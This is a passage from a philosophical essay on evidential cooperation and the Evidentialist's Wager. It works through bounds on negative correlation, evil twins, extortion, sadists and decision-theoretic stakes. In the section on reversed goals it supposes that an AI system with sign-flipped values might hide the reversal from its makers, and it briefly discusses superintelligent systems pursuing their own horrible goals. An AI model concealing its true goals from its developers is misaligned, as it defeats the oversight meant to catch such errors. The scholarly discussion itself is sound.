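Two agents can also disagree when they have the same information. Suppose Ada and Ben have read each other's decision procedures, which are too complicated for either to work out in full. Ada's rules of thumb about such procedures lead her to think that Ben cooperates with probability 0.3 if she cooperates and 0.5 if she defects. Her d is −0.2, so she defects. Ben has learned different rules of thumb, and thinks he would have been more likely to cooperate if she had. Ada's 0.3 applied only if she cooperated,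 so the outcome of the game can't show that it was wrong.

A belief about what Ben would do if Ada's procedure gave a different answer from the one it does give can't be checked against anything. By contrast, agents who disagree about a digit of π can calculate it, and an agent that is often wrong about such things will keep running into the consequences. Two agents could agree on every observation and every theorem and still disagree about the sign of d. The problem is worse between distant agents, because neither ever sees what the other did. Ada couldn't fix this by sometimes cooperating at random, because a choice made by a coin is not evidence about how anyone reasons.

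Oesterheld is less pessimistic. He says working out which choices correlate is like finding the maxim behind an act in Kant's ethics, which nobody seems to know precisely how to do. But he thinks the correlations, unlike the maxims, would follow from a full account of rational belief and decision. He says such an account would probably depend on one's starting probabilities, but that it probably still makes sense to speak of a correct one. Capable reasoners might also converge in practice, if a small set of methods turns out to be best for predicting most procedures. Almost everyone already agrees about an exact copy, or about a program that visibly runs another program and reverses its output. Disagreements are likely to concern agents who only partly resemble us, and ECL depends mostly on such agents.

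Replacing evidence with the logical connections of functional decision theory does not help either. Soares and Levinstein, who defend the theory, say that fully specifying it would require an account of when two algorithms are similar, which they leave to future work. According to *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, it is also unclear how the theory's logical connection extends from exact copies to near-copies. Without an account of similarity, it is equally unclear when a partly similar procedure counts as an inverted one.

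"Negatively correlated" therefore describes how one agent's probabilities relate her choice to another agent's, not a trait of the other agent. If Ada and Ben had the same probabilities, and her cooperating made his cooperating less likely, then his cooperating would also make hers less likely. If their probabilities differ, Ada can regard Ben as anti-correlated while he regards her as a near-copy. The number of anti-correlated agents in the universe would then depend on whose probabilities were used to count them, even if everyone agreed about which agents exist and what they do.

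## How much negative correlation a population can hold

No one can coherently believe that everybody is anti-correlated with everybody else. Oesterheld illustrates this with three agents, A, B and C. If B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C always does the same as A. So at most two of the three pairs can be perfectly opposed, whereas all three can match perfectly. This difference grows with the population. Oesterheld therefore argues that the possible harm from negative correlation is small compared with the possible benefit from positive correlation.

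### The bound on the average covariance

Let c be 1 if an agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the variance of c is p(1 − p). This measures how uncertain the choice is. It is zero if the choice is certain and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. The covariance of two agents' choices is

Cov(c₁, c₂) = P(both cooperate) − P(agent 1 cooperates) × P(agent 2 cooperates).

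Suppose two agents each cooperate with probability 1/2. If they always make the same choice, their covariance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If they always make different choices, it is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. In general, the covariance equals the evidence shift d multiplied by the variance of the chooser's choice, so it has the same sign as d. Oesterheld uses covariances rather than correlations because covariances can be meaningfully added.

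Now let S be the number of cooperators among n agents. The variance of S is the sum of the n individual variances plus the sum of the covariances over all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different agents. A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The individual variances add up to at most n/4, so the covariances must add up to at least −n/4. Dividing by the number of pairs gives Oesterheld's bound:

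average covariance ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

The maximum covariance is 1/4 for any n, because all the agents could match perfectly. The sum of an agent's covariances with the n − 1 others, averaged over all agents, is between −1/4 and (n − 1)/4.

| Number of agents | Lower bound on average covariance | Lower bound on the average agent's total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
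| 101 | −0.0025 | −0.25 | 25 |
| 1 billion | about −0.00000000025 | −0.25 | about 250 million |

An even number of agents can reach the lower bound if each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but the number who cooperate is always exactly half. In the earlier example where exactly one of three agents cooperates, the average covariance is −1/9, slightly above the bound of −1/8.

The bound limits the total, not how many agents can be anti-correlated. Suppose a billion agents fall into two equal groups, and each agent does the same as its own group and the opposite of the other. Each agent then has 499,999,999 matches and 500,000,000 opposites. Slightly more than half of all pairs are opposed, but the matches and opposites almost cancel, leaving each agent with a total of −1/4.

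### What the average agent's choice is evidence of

If all the agents' choices have the same variance, dividing the covariances by that variance gives the evidence shifts. The average agent's shifts then add up to at least −1, so its cooperation is evidence of at most one fewer cooperator among the others. In the donation game, losing one cooperator would cost it $2 on top of the $5 it gives up. The agent also adds itself as a cooperator, so on average an agent's cooperation never lowers the expected total number of cooperators.

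So with equal variances, the average agent's cooperation can't be evidence that there are ten million fewer cooperators, the number in the earlier example with a billion agents, but it could easily be evidence that there are ten million more.

The assumption of equal variances matters. Suppose each of 100 agents cooperates with a probability of one in a million, and at most one of them cooperates at a time. A further 100 agents all defect if one of the first 100 cooperates, and otherwise exactly half of them cooperate. The shifts add up to about −50 for each of the rare cooperators and about −1 for each of the others, so the average is roughly −25. This doesn't violate the bound on covariances, because choices that are almost certain have tiny variances and so contribute little to the total. But the bound still allows a large negative total shift for an agent who finds herself cooperating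 after thinking it almost impossible that she would.

### Agents the chooser can't tell apart

If the chooser can't tell the agents apart, de Finetti's theorem gives a stronger conclusion for infinite populations: no two agents' choices are negatively correlated. The agents' choices are then exchangeable, meaning that she assigns the same probabilities however the agents are relabeled. Mai (2019) explains in *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* that the correlation coefficient between any two of n exchangeable variables is at least −1/(n − 1). This lower limit rises to zero as n grows.

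According to the theorem, the choices in such a sequence are independent and follow the same distribution once we condition on some common factor. Here that factor is the unknown share s of agents who cooperate. Given s, two agents both cooperate with probability s², so

Cov(c₁, c₂) = E[s²] − E[s]² = Var(s),

which is never negative. In the earlier example, where the share of cooperators was equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%, this gives a d of about 0.00025. That may seem negligible, but in a population of a billion it corresponds to about 250,000 more cooperators.

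Oesterheld notes that there are infinitely many agents in most multiverse theories, so the infinite case may be the relevant one. The theorem is also useful for large finite populations. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), the common-factor description can fail for a finite exchangeable sequence, but it can approximate the sequence better the further the sequence could be extended. It fails for the three agents of whom exactly one cooperates. Their choices have a correlation of −1/2, but the correlation among four exchangeable agents can't be below −1/3, so we can't add even one more agent and keep the group exchangeable.

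Exchangeability is a strong assumption because it has to cover the chooser too. If she knows that she reasons differently from everyone else, she can't treat her own choice as another draw from the population. But she may know that contrarians exist without knowing whether she is one. If she has no idea which agent she is, and all of them are equally likely to cooperate, then her covariance with a randomly chosen other agent equals the average covariance across all pairs in the population, and the bound applies to her.

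### The contrarian exception

The bound allows one agent to have a very negative total. Suppose n − 1 agents do the same thing and one contrarian does the opposite, with cooperation and defection equally likely for everyone. The contrarian's covariances add up to −(n − 1)/4, while the highest possible total is (n − 1)/4. With 101 agents, her total is −25, and if she cooperates, all 100 others defect. Each of the others matches 99 agents and opposes one, for a total of 98/4 = 24.5. The average over all 101 agents is about 24, far above the bound.

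Such an exception can exist even if the other agents are only weakly correlated with one another. Suppose that all choices have the same variance, and that the chooser's choice has a correlation of −0.01 with each of a billion others. Her choice can't explain more variance in the number of cooperators than there is in total, so the others must be positively correlated with one another, but only by about 0.01² = 0.0001 on average. Cooperation by one of them would typically be evidence of about 100,000 more cooperators, while hers would be evidence of ten million fewer. So the average correlation in a population could be slightly positive even though one member's cooperation is evidence of far less cooperation by the others.

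Oesterheld acknowledges this gap and draws his conclusion only for people who have no reason to think their covariance with others is far below average.

### Extending the bound to opposite values

So far the bound covers only choices, so it doesn't limit the harm from evil twins, whose choices are perfectly correlated with the altruist's. The following calculation, which is not in Oesterheld's paper, extends the bound to them with one change to his derivation.

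For the doctors and poisoners who face Newcomb's problem, let c be 1 if an agent takes only box B, and let s be +1 for a doctor and −1 for a poisoner. For any two agents i and j, the product sᵢsⱼ is +1 if they have the same values and −1 if their values are opposite. The product is therefore how much agent i values agent j taking only box B, in units of nine lives saved if i is a doctor or nine lives taken if i is a poisoner.

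Now replace the number of cooperators with the signed sum Σ sᵢcᵢ, which is the number of doctors who take one box minus the number of poisoners who do. Its variance can't be negative either. Each sign squared is 1, so the individual variances are the same as before, and they still add up to at most n/4. The covariances now carry the signs:

Σ sᵢsⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ≥ −n/4, summed over all ordered pairs of different agents.

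So the average agent's total, measured by its own values, is again at least −1/4. If the variances are equal, its taking one box is evidence of a loss elsewhere worth at most nine lives. It gains exactly nine lives from its own boxes, so at worst the gain and loss cancel.

Suppose 100 agents, 60 doctors and 40 poisoners, always choose alike, and each is equally likely to take one box or both. A doctor shares her values with 59 others and has 40 evil twins, so her total is (59 − 40)/4 = +4.75. A poisoner's total is (39 − 60)/4 = −5.25. The average over all 100 agents is 0.6 × 4.75 − 0.4 × 5.25 = +0.75.

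A doctor who takes one box should therefore expect a net 19 × 9 = 171 more lives saved elsewhere, in addition to the nine she saves herself. With 40 doctors and 60 poisoners, she should expect a net 21 × 9 = 189 more lives lost elsewhere, so she would do better to take both boxes. The average would still be +0.75, but that doesn't help her, because it counts the poisoners' successes as gains. With 50 of each, everyone's total is −0.25, which is the lowest possible average.

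The extension also assumes that there are only two camps, so that an enemy's enemy is always a friend. Suppose instead that each of the 100 agents wants its own region to flourish and every other region to suffer. If they all choose alike, each has 99 opponents and no allies, so each agent's total, and therefore the average, is −99/4 = −24.75. This is far below the extension's limit of −0.25. No assignment of signs can represent these values, since any three agents would need three different signs and there are only two. The extended bound therefore doesn't rule out large negative totals when every agent wishes harm on all the others.

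### The prudential argument

Oesterheld suggests that the imbalance between positive and negative covariances gives us a prudential reason to assume that the positive ones dominate. If they do, a great deal may depend on what we choose, and if they don't, our choices are evidence of very little, so we lose little by having assumed wrongly. He adds that the details of the argument, and whether it works at all, depend on how likely we think different covariances are.

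The donation game shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose a player thinks there are two possibilities, and that her choice is no evidence about which is true. Either all 20 players decide alike, so her shifts add up to 19, or her shifts add up to −1, the lowest possible total with equal variances. In the first case, cooperating is worth 19 × $2 − $5 = $33 more to her than defecting. In the second, it is worth $5 + $2 = $7 less. She should therefore cooperate if the probability that they all decide alike is above 7/40, or 17.5%. With a billion players, the threshold would be 3.5 in a billion.

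At such low probabilities, the argument starts to look like a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines the decision. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* accepts this worry for someone who thinks she probably influences nobody but has a small chance of influencing everyone at once, but not for someone who has many small, largely independent influences. So the prudential argument is more convincing for someone who expects many weak positive correlations than for someone who is nearly sure there are none.

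The comparison also assumes that −1 is the worst total the chooser needs to consider. This is reasonable if she sees herself as a random member of a population with equal variances, but not if she could be the exception. If she thinks her d for each of a billion others is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, the two possibilities cancel and the argument gives her no reason to cooperate.

She doesn't have to be certain that she is in the majority, though. In the population split 60 to 40, her shifts, weighted by her values, add up to +19 if her camp is the larger one and −21 if it is the smaller one. If q is her probability that it is the smaller one, her expected total is

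19(1 − q) − 21q = 19 − 40q,

which is positive as long as q is below 47.5%. If her only evidence is that she is one of the 100, q is 40% and her expected total is +3. For one contrarian among 101 agents, the totals are +98 and −100, so she would need to be at least 49.5% confident that she is the contrarian before her expected total stopped being positive. The argument therefore survives considerable doubt about whether she is typical, but the imbalance in the bound contributes little to this. What matters most is her probability of being in the majority, which depends on how common opposed agents are.

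She may not be able to settle on such a probability. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes someone who gives acausal influence a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, she knows only that the expected value of her act lies between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it isn't, the expected value is 10^20. Overall, the expected value lies roughly between −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, so she doesn't know whether the act is good or bad. If she could be confident that she was typical, the bound would remove nearly all of the negative part of this range, but if she might be in the minority, the negative part could be almost as large as the positive part.

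## How common opposed agents are, including extortionists and malevolent actors

An altruist who is probably in the majority can treat her good choices as evidence that the universe is better, even if some agents oppose her. But nobody can observe distant agents, so any estimate of how many oppose her has to come from reasoning about how minds arise and what they come to want.

Suppose a share g of the agents correlated with her are doctors, a share e are poisoners, and the rest want things that don't matter to her. If d is the same for all, each contributes 9d(g − e) lives on average. With g at 2%, e at 1% and d at 0.01, a billion such agents contribute 900,000 lives, even though 97% contribute nothing. So even very rare opposed agents can determine what she should do, if agents on her side are rarer.

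### Why allies might outnumber enemies

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the chooser has weak evidence that good twins are more common than evil ones, because she knows of one agent who reasons as she does and shares her values, namely herself, and of no evil twin. How much one case should count depends on what one believed beforehand. For example, someone who considers every ratio of doctors to poisoners equally likely should, by Laplace's rule of succession, expect two thirds to be doctors after meeting one doctor, while someone nearly certain that the numbers are equal should hardly change her mind.

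Even this may be too generous. Suppose again that 100 agents always choose alike, and that 60 are doctors and 40 are poisoners, or the reverse, with equal probability. A doctor who treats herself as a random draw from the 100 is 60% confident that doctors are the majority, so she favours taking one box. Every poisoner can argue in the same way that poisoners are probably the majority. An updateless doctor would instead ask which policy she would have chosen, with the same values, before she learned that she was one of the doctors. Both majorities were equally likely then, so taking one box had an expected value of zero.

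She has a better argument from natural selection. Like Oesterheld, the LessWrong critic who found "anti-correlated" unclear expects contrarians to be rare. The critic argues that the agents who exist have survived partly because they decide well, so their choices should mostly be positively correlated with hers. This makes a negative d unlikely but doesn't settle the sign of v.

Evolution might favour some values too. Minds on different planets may well agree that happiness is better than suffering, even though they probably won't agree on whether a room looks better in red or green. Suffering tends to accompany injury and deprivation, and animals that sought out injury would leave few descendants. A comment on *acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds some evidence, though only from one person's impression of human ethics. The commenter thought that none of the moral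 philosophies considered there opposed reducing suffering, except in special cases such as retribution, whereas other norms either conflicted with some of them or were very specific.

The evolutionary argument explains why an animal would avoid its own suffering, but not why it would mind anyone else's. This matters less than one might expect, because an agent who cares only about its own kind can still do things an altruist values. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who care only about other Namuhs, as an example of agents we cannot help because they could not exist in our part of the multiverse. But if a Namuh doctor takes one box and saves ten Namuhs, an impartial altruist counts ten lives saved. The doctor's v is +9, although he would do nothing to help the altruist or her kind.

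An agent is therefore good news for her if it wants something that she considers good, even if it isn't an altruist and doesn't share her values in any detail. Parents who want their children to live and patients who want to recover both meet this condition. This is probably the best reason to expect v to be positive on average among evolved agents, because a parent's aims are much more common than a poisoner's.

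The exception is an agent who prospers at someone else's expense. In Oesterheld's story about an agent who cares for art, the agent's world contains many interesting things, but also blood sports and suffering wild animals. If agents in such a world used their gains from Newcomb's problem to build more arenas, their success would be bad news for an altruist even if they didn't want to hurt anyone.

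Ordinary agents can also be opposed to an altruist with respect to one kind of act. Treutlein gives the example of moral advocacy. If she campaigns for her own values, this is evidence that agents elsewhere campaign for theirs, and the campaigns may cancel out. An agent with whom she could trade art for the relief of suffering is opposed to her when she decides whether to campaign. The number of opposed agents therefore depends on the decision she is making.

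### Selection for good reasoning but not for good values

The LessWrong critic's first argument against the Wager concerns evil twins and relies on the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If the universe favours agents who decide well, but doesn't favour agents who share the altruist's goals, we might expect about as many evil twins as good twins. Their contributions would cancel, leaving only what happens with her own boxes.

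As the critic acknowledges, the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that minds with opposite values are equally common, because it is only a claim about which minds are possible. The critic therefore adds that the universe is very unlikely to select for our particular values. That seems right, but defenders of the Wager can accept it. They only need minds that prefer happiness to suffering to be somewhat more common than minds with the reverse preference, and preferring happiness to suffering is much less specific than human morality.

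Evil twins would be rare even in a universe that didn't select for values at all. Suppose we describe each agent's values by the weight, positive or negative, it gives to each of n unrelated matters. We can then measure the similarity of two agents' values on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). If the values are random and no direction is favoured, the average similarity is zero and the standard deviation is 1/√n. With 100 matters, the standard deviation is 0.1, and far fewer than one agent in a million has a similarity to the altruist below −0.5.

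The average is still zero, so the critic's balance holds in this model. But nearly everyone contributes almost nothing to the sum, so a small group of minds that selection has pushed towards one side could determine its sign.

The critic based his intuition mainly on digital minds, whose goals don't come from natural selection. He suggested that a superintelligent system pursuing its own goals would most likely do things we consider horrible. This is plausible, but a system can do horrible things without having values opposite to ours. If it turns a lifeless region into staples, an altruist who doesn't care about staples loses nothing, and if people live there, she loses whatever the system destroys. An evil twin would use the same resources to cause as much suffering as possible. The staple-making system and the evil twin may both count as opposed agents, but the twin is far worse for her.

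He also gave a reason to discount the most powerful systems, at least in Newcomb's problem. An agent faces that problem only if something can predict it, so a system that dominates its region will not face the problem if nothing else there is clever enough to predict it. But the dominant system could still create weaker ones that do face the problem, and the argument does not apply to cooperation games, which need no predictor.

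In a follow-up, the critic backed away from the even split. He had no argument that opposed digital minds would outnumber friendly ones, and he saw some reasons to expect the reverse. He now thought large numbers of opposed minds would most likely come from extortion or malevolence, though he considered both improbable.

### Extortion

An extortionist chooses an act because it is bad by his target's values. He threatens to burn down a barn because its owner loves it, whereas someone who burns it for the insurance would do so whether or not anybody loved it. The extortionist has to find out what the owner cares about, threaten to destroy it unless she pays, and get her to believe him. If she stopped caring about the barn, he would look for something else to threaten.

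An extortionist opposes his target only as a means to an end. He may ultimately want money or staples, and she could perhaps trade with him over those. He gains nothing from destroying something that nobody would pay to protect, except perhaps a reputation for carrying out his threats, whereas an evil twin would destroy what she values even if she never found out.

Whether an extortionist is an opposed agent depends on how his conduct is connected with the altruist's. Suppose he faces the predictor's boxes, they contain poison, and he reasons about them as the altruist does. If she takes one box, that is evidence that he has ten doses to threaten people with instead of one. If his targets always pay, nobody dies, and the altruist loses only the good that the money would otherwise have done. If they refuse half the time and he carries out half of the refused threats, the nine extra doses kill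 9 × 1/4 = 2.25 people on average.

So an extortionist's v is negative but closer to zero than a poisoner's, and it depends on what his targets do. Some of those targets may also be correlated with the altruist, so she can't add up d × v one agent at a time and has to consider an extortionist and his targets together.

When the choice is whether to give in to threats, the extortionist's conduct depends on his prediction of what the target will do. Suppose altruists in many places face extortionists and all decide alike. Each threat is to kill 100 people, and giving in uses up resources that would have saved 30. An extortionist always threatens a target who would give in. If the target would refuse, he foresees this with probability f and makes no threat. Otherwise he makes the threat, meets a refusal, and carries it out with probability h. The expected loss per target is then

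- 30 lives if the altruists give in
- 100(1 − f)h lives if they refuse.

If f is 0.9 and h is 0.5, an expected 5 people die per target when targets refuse. An altruist who refuses should therefore expect 25 fewer deaths for each target elsewhere than if she had given in. Her refusal makes threats less likely, so the extortionists count in favour of refusing. If f is only 0.2, an expected 40 people die per target when targets refuse, and her refusal is evidence of 10 more deaths for each target elsewhere than if she had given in. The extortionists want the same things in both cases. They are opposed to an altruist who refuses only when they are too poor at foreseeing refusals, or too ready to carry out their threats, for refusal to deter them.

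Extortion between regions that can't reach each other would be harder than extortion within one. The extortionist would have to simulate the altruist closely, threaten people in his own region, and want something done in hers. She would also have to work out that he exists and what he demands, since he can't send her a message. If she never thinks of him, his threat can't influence her, and he gains nothing by carrying it out. Most extortion that matters to her is therefore likely to happen within other regions, between agents who can communicate.

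Because altruists care about strangers, extortionists have more to threaten them with. But this depends on an altruist's values, which she already knows, rather than on her choice between the boxes, so taking one box doesn't make her think such extortion is more likely.

### Agents who value harm itself

A malevolent agent in the strict sense wants others' suffering for its own sake. It has no demands, so nobody can pay it to stop, and targets who refuse don't deter it. If a sadist gets ten doses of poison, he uses all ten. His v is the full −9 whatever his victims do.

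His d is less certain, because it depends on the altruist's reasons. If she takes one box because of the Wager, she is acting out of concern for distant strangers. Someone who enjoys tormenting the people in front of him has no such reason to care what happens far away. Her choice is therefore little evidence about his, unless they share another reason, such as the ordinary EDT argument about one's own boxes. The closest counterpart to an impartial altruist is an impartial sadist, who wants strangers to suffer even if he will never know about it.

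Impartial sadists seem very rare among humans. Many people give money to relieve the suffering of strangers, but it is hard to find anyone who pays to increase it. Human cruelty usually has a particular victim, and often a grievance behind it. Retribution, the exception in the comment on moral philosophies, also has a limited target. A doctor who would poison the guilty and cure everyone else still has a positive v as long as he considers most of his patients innocent. Humans are the only case we can examine, and minds on other planets may not follow this pattern.

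Even if opposed agents are rare, they can do enough harm to outweigh the good that other agents do. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 correlated agents are doctors with one set of boxes each, and the last is a sadist who controls 1,000 sets. If all of them take one box from each set, the doctors save an extra 999 × 9 = 8,991 lives and the sadist kills an extra 1,000 × 9 = 9,000 people, a net loss of 9 lives.

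So she needs to know the share of influence that malevolent agents hold, which may exceed their share of the population. Ruthless people may be unusually willing to do what it takes to gain power, and a malevolent digital mind might be able to copy itself. But a sadist who rules a region also wants food, safety and loyal supporters, and he may use most of his resources to get them.

### Goals with the wrong sign

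An evil twin could also arise if someone tried to give a system good goals but accidentally reversed them. Most writing about wrongly specified goals concerns omissions, which have different consequences. Oesterheld discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. For example, a system that pursued everything people value except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single, highly optimised experience.

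Oesterheld accepts that small omissions can do serious damage, but he doubts that they make all flawed goals equally bad. He argues that a world of repetitive happiness would be boring but much better than a world full of suffering. He adds that this judgement may reflect his own values, which give strong priority to preventing suffering. An omission lowers v from a large positive number, possibly to around zero. For v to become large and negative, the system would have to represent what people value and then work against it.

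A system with randomly chosen goals would hardly ever do that, because working against human values in every detail takes as much information about them as promoting them does. Sign errors should therefore occur mainly in attempts that get nearly everything else right. Suppose a fraction a of all attempts capture the content of human values, and a fraction r of those reverse the sign. Then a(1 − r) of all attempts produce systems that share our values, and ar produce systems that oppose them. The ratio between them is

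(1 − r) / r,

which doesn't depend on a. If specifying human values is very hard, there will be few systems of either kind, but the balance between the two stays the same. With r at 1%, there are 99 good systems for each reversed one.

The true rate could well be lower. From the start, a system with completely reversed goals would do the opposite of what its makers wanted, and they would probably notice unless it hid the reversal. They could more easily overlook a missing component, such as boredom.

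But the altruist may think the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good. If she considers a reversed system R times as bad as a correct one is good, the reversed systems outweigh the correct ones whenever the error rate r exceeds 1/(1 + R). This threshold is one half when R is 1, but only 1% when R is 99. Two altruists could therefore agree on the facts about every system in the universe and still disagree about whether the systems are good news overall, because one gives more weight to suffering.

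### Whether hostile agents need a counterpart

The LessWrong critic thinks extortion and malevolence are improbable because both probably require another agent that is on our side and about as intelligent as the hostile one. In our own future, he suggests, this would mean that we had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) but still faced an extorting or malevolent system. If we have a 30% chance of solving alignment, and a 5% chance of facing such a system if we do, the probability of both is 1.5%, compared with 28.5% for solving alignment without facing one.

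This is partly convincing for extortion. An agent much stronger than everyone around it could usually take what it wanted without threatening anybody, so extortion suggests some balance of power. The target also has to care about the threatened harm, so a threat matters to the altruist only if the target shares some of her values. If the target cares only about staples, for example, the extortionist will threaten to destroy staples, and the altruist has no reason to mind.

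But this target needn't be an aligned AI system. It could be a person who knows a password or a government that controls a port, so extortion can occur where nobody has solved alignment. The argument then supports only the weaker claim that extortionists who matter to the altruist have targets who are at least partly on her side. This makes it harder for them to outnumber her allies, although one extortionist with many victims to threaten could still do more harm than one ally does good.

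The argument fails for malevolent agents. A sadist needs victims but not a rival, and can do the most harm in a region where nobody is strong enough to resist. A sadist also needn't be an AI, since evolution could have produced one on another planet, however AI turns out on ours.

A similar conjunction is required if the sadist wants a powerful AI system to do the harm for him. The system must reliably pursue his goals, so somebody must have solved the same technical problem that altruists need to solve. But the difficulty of that problem affects both sides, as it does with sign errors. If malevolent people control 2% of the systems that work as intended, there are 49 other working systems for each malevolent one, however common working systems are. Whether malevolent systems are outnumbered depends mostly on who controls the technology, and we can infer little about that from the difficulty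 of alignment.

The critic's conclusion that opposed agents are probably a minority still seems right. The rarity of impartial malevolence supports it better than his conjunction does. But that rarity doesn't show that a malevolent minority would have little power.

### When correlation follows values

The comparisons so far assume that the altruist's choice is equally good evidence about good twins and evil twins. ECL, which relies on correlation between agents with different values, needs something close to this assumption. Oesterheld considers the objection that people are correlated only with near-copies, who would largely share their values anyway. He replies that followers of EDT, for example, can have any values and use many different methods to assign conditional probabilities.

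The freedom to use different methods seems to weaken his argument. Two followers of EDT who assign conditional probabilities differently may well decide differently, so sharing the theory is not enough to correlate them.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that correlated agents must have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have received compatible evidence. He imagines Alice, who has just had lunch and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Her opponent could be Alice before lunch, or a randomly chosen superrational agent with whom she shares no history. He expects readers to agree that her choice is much more likely to match her earlier self's than the random agent's.

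Buhler compares correlated decisions to similarities between animals. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, they usually have a common ancestor. Species with separate histories sometimes evolve the same traits, but they become this similar much less often. He thinks that correlated decisions likewise tend to come from shared genes, experiences or mental architecture. Since these also shape what agents value, agents whose decisions correlate with Alice's should either roughly share her values or have values that she can hardly predict.

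When Buhler finally posted the piece, he warned that it did not necessarily reflect his current views, and he considered DiGiovanni's version of the argument better. DiGiovanni, whose model ties correlation to shared values, doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AI systems do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too. Both mainly criticise ECL, but their view also makes evil twins less important.

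Suppose the altruist's d is 0.1 for good twins and 0.01 for evil twins. Evil twins would then have to outnumber good twins ten to one to cancel them out. With 1,000 good twins and 5,000 evil twins, her taking one box is still evidence of 9 × (1,000 × 0.1 − 5,000 × 0.01) = 450 more lives saved. This supports the Wager, because distant agents who share her values are enough to raise the stakes on EDT.

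The correlation might also weaken gradually as values diverge. Agents who disagree with Alice about art but agree with her about suffering could then be correlated with her strongly enough to trade, while her exact opposites would hardly count. This would suit supporters of ECL best, but nobody has measured how quickly the correlation weakens. Buhler thinks correlation is so fragile that Alice's mood, or how someone presents an idea to her, could break it. If so, her d may be small even for good twins, and they would have to be very numerous to matter.

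The argument from shared origins works because the same history usually shapes both how a mind reasons and what it wants, but something can change a mind's values while leaving its reasoning intact. A system whose goals are reversed by a sign error has almost the same origins as the system its makers intended, and might reason about Newcomb's problem in the same way. Two siblings might learn to reason from the same parents and books, yet one becomes cruel. In cases like these, opposite values don't imply a weak correlation. An altruist who accepts Buhler's argument should therefore worry less about sadists who evolved on distant planets and more about minds that were once very similar to hers.

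## Calculating what opposed agents change in a decision

Once the altruist has estimated how many agents oppose her, she can use that estimate in a decision. The Wager is a good test case because MacAskill and colleagues give exact numbers for their claim that distant agents raise the stakes only under EDT. Opposed agents could lower those stakes again or reverse what EDT recommends.

### The Wager in numbers

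Their main case, Moral Newcomb, is the one with the boxes of medicine, except that the predictor is now right 99% of the time. On EDT, the altruist can expect to save 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives if she takes only box B ("one-boxing") and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives if she takes both ("two-boxing"). One-boxing is therefore better by 8.8 lives on EDT, while two-boxing is better by one life on CDT.

She then weights each theory's stake by her credence in it, or how likely she thinks it is to be correct. If her credence is c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT, and there are no distant agents to consider, she should one-box when 8.8c is more than 1 − c, which means when c is above about 10.2%. If her credence in EDT is only 1%, one-boxing breaks even when EDT's stake is 11.25 times as large, or 99 lives.

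Distant agents can make up the difference. Suppose each faces similar boxes, shares her values, and is one percentage point more likely to one-box if she one-boxes. Each then has a d of 0.01 and a v of 8.8, and so adds 0.088 lives. She needs 1,025 such agents to make up the missing 90.2 lives. The stake under CDT is still one life, because she has no effect on any of them.

Someone could reject the weighting and follow whichever theory she thinks most likely. MacAskill and colleagues give two cases to show why this seems wrong. In the first, an opaque box holds a million doses if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and a transparent box holds a stick of gum. Leaving the gum seems sensible even to people who lean towards CDT. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and the gum if the predictor foresaw that she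 would take only the opaque box. Here taking both boxes seems right. The difference in stakes can explain why our intuitions change, but neither theory alone can, because EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing in both.

They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that settles which decision theory is correct and costs $5. On EDT, buying the book and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing straight away, and on CDT, buying it and then two-boxing is worse than two-boxing straight away. But with up to ten lives at stake, not buying the book seems reckless.

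These cases don't settle the matter. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure whether to weight the theories by credence, how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. "The Evidentialist's Wager" calls this regress a major challenge and assumes that it has a solution. It therefore argues only that if an altruist should hedge between the theories, she should usually do what EDT recommends.

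### An evil twin with half the money

The weighting also requires a common scale for the two theories. In the Wager, both use the same values for outcomes, since they differ only in which probabilities they use. This might seem to bias the comparison towards EDT, and a similar worry arises when weighing total against average utilitarianism. If we set the two theories' stakes equal in a world with one person, total utilitarianism has a million times as much at stake in a world with a million people, and nearly always outweighs average utilitarianism.

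MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlation lowers the stakes on EDT. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds $20,000 for the same charity if the predictor, again 99% reliable, foresaw one-boxing. The altruist's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, and his choice is perfectly correlated with hers. He will give his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels out a dollar she gives.

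Without the twin, EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $20,000 = $19,800 and two-boxing at 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000 = $10,200, a difference of $9,600. The twin's amounts are half as large and count against her, so his d is 1 and his v is −$4,800. This reduces EDT's stake to $4,800, while CDT's remains $10,000. The credence in EDT she needs to one-box therefore rises from about 51% to about 68%.

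A second twin of this kind would reduce EDT's stake to zero, and a third would make EDT favour two-boxing by $4,800. With five, EDT would favour two-boxing by $14,400, which is more than CDT has at stake. So adding opposed agents lowers the stakes on EDT up to a point, and then raises them in favour of the other option.

### How many opposed agents it takes

The same reasoning gives thresholds for Moral Newcomb. The paper doesn't state them, but they follow from its numbers. Let D be the number of distant agents who count in favour of one-boxing minus the number who count against it, and suppose that each contributes 0.088 lives in one direction or the other. Good twins and contrarian poisoners then add one to D, while evil twins and contrarian doctors subtract one. EDT's stake in one-boxing is

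8.8 + 0.088D = 8.8 × (1 + 0.01D) lives.

| D | EDT's stake in one-boxing (lives) | Best choice if certain of EDT | Best choice at 1% credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 888.8 | one box | one box |
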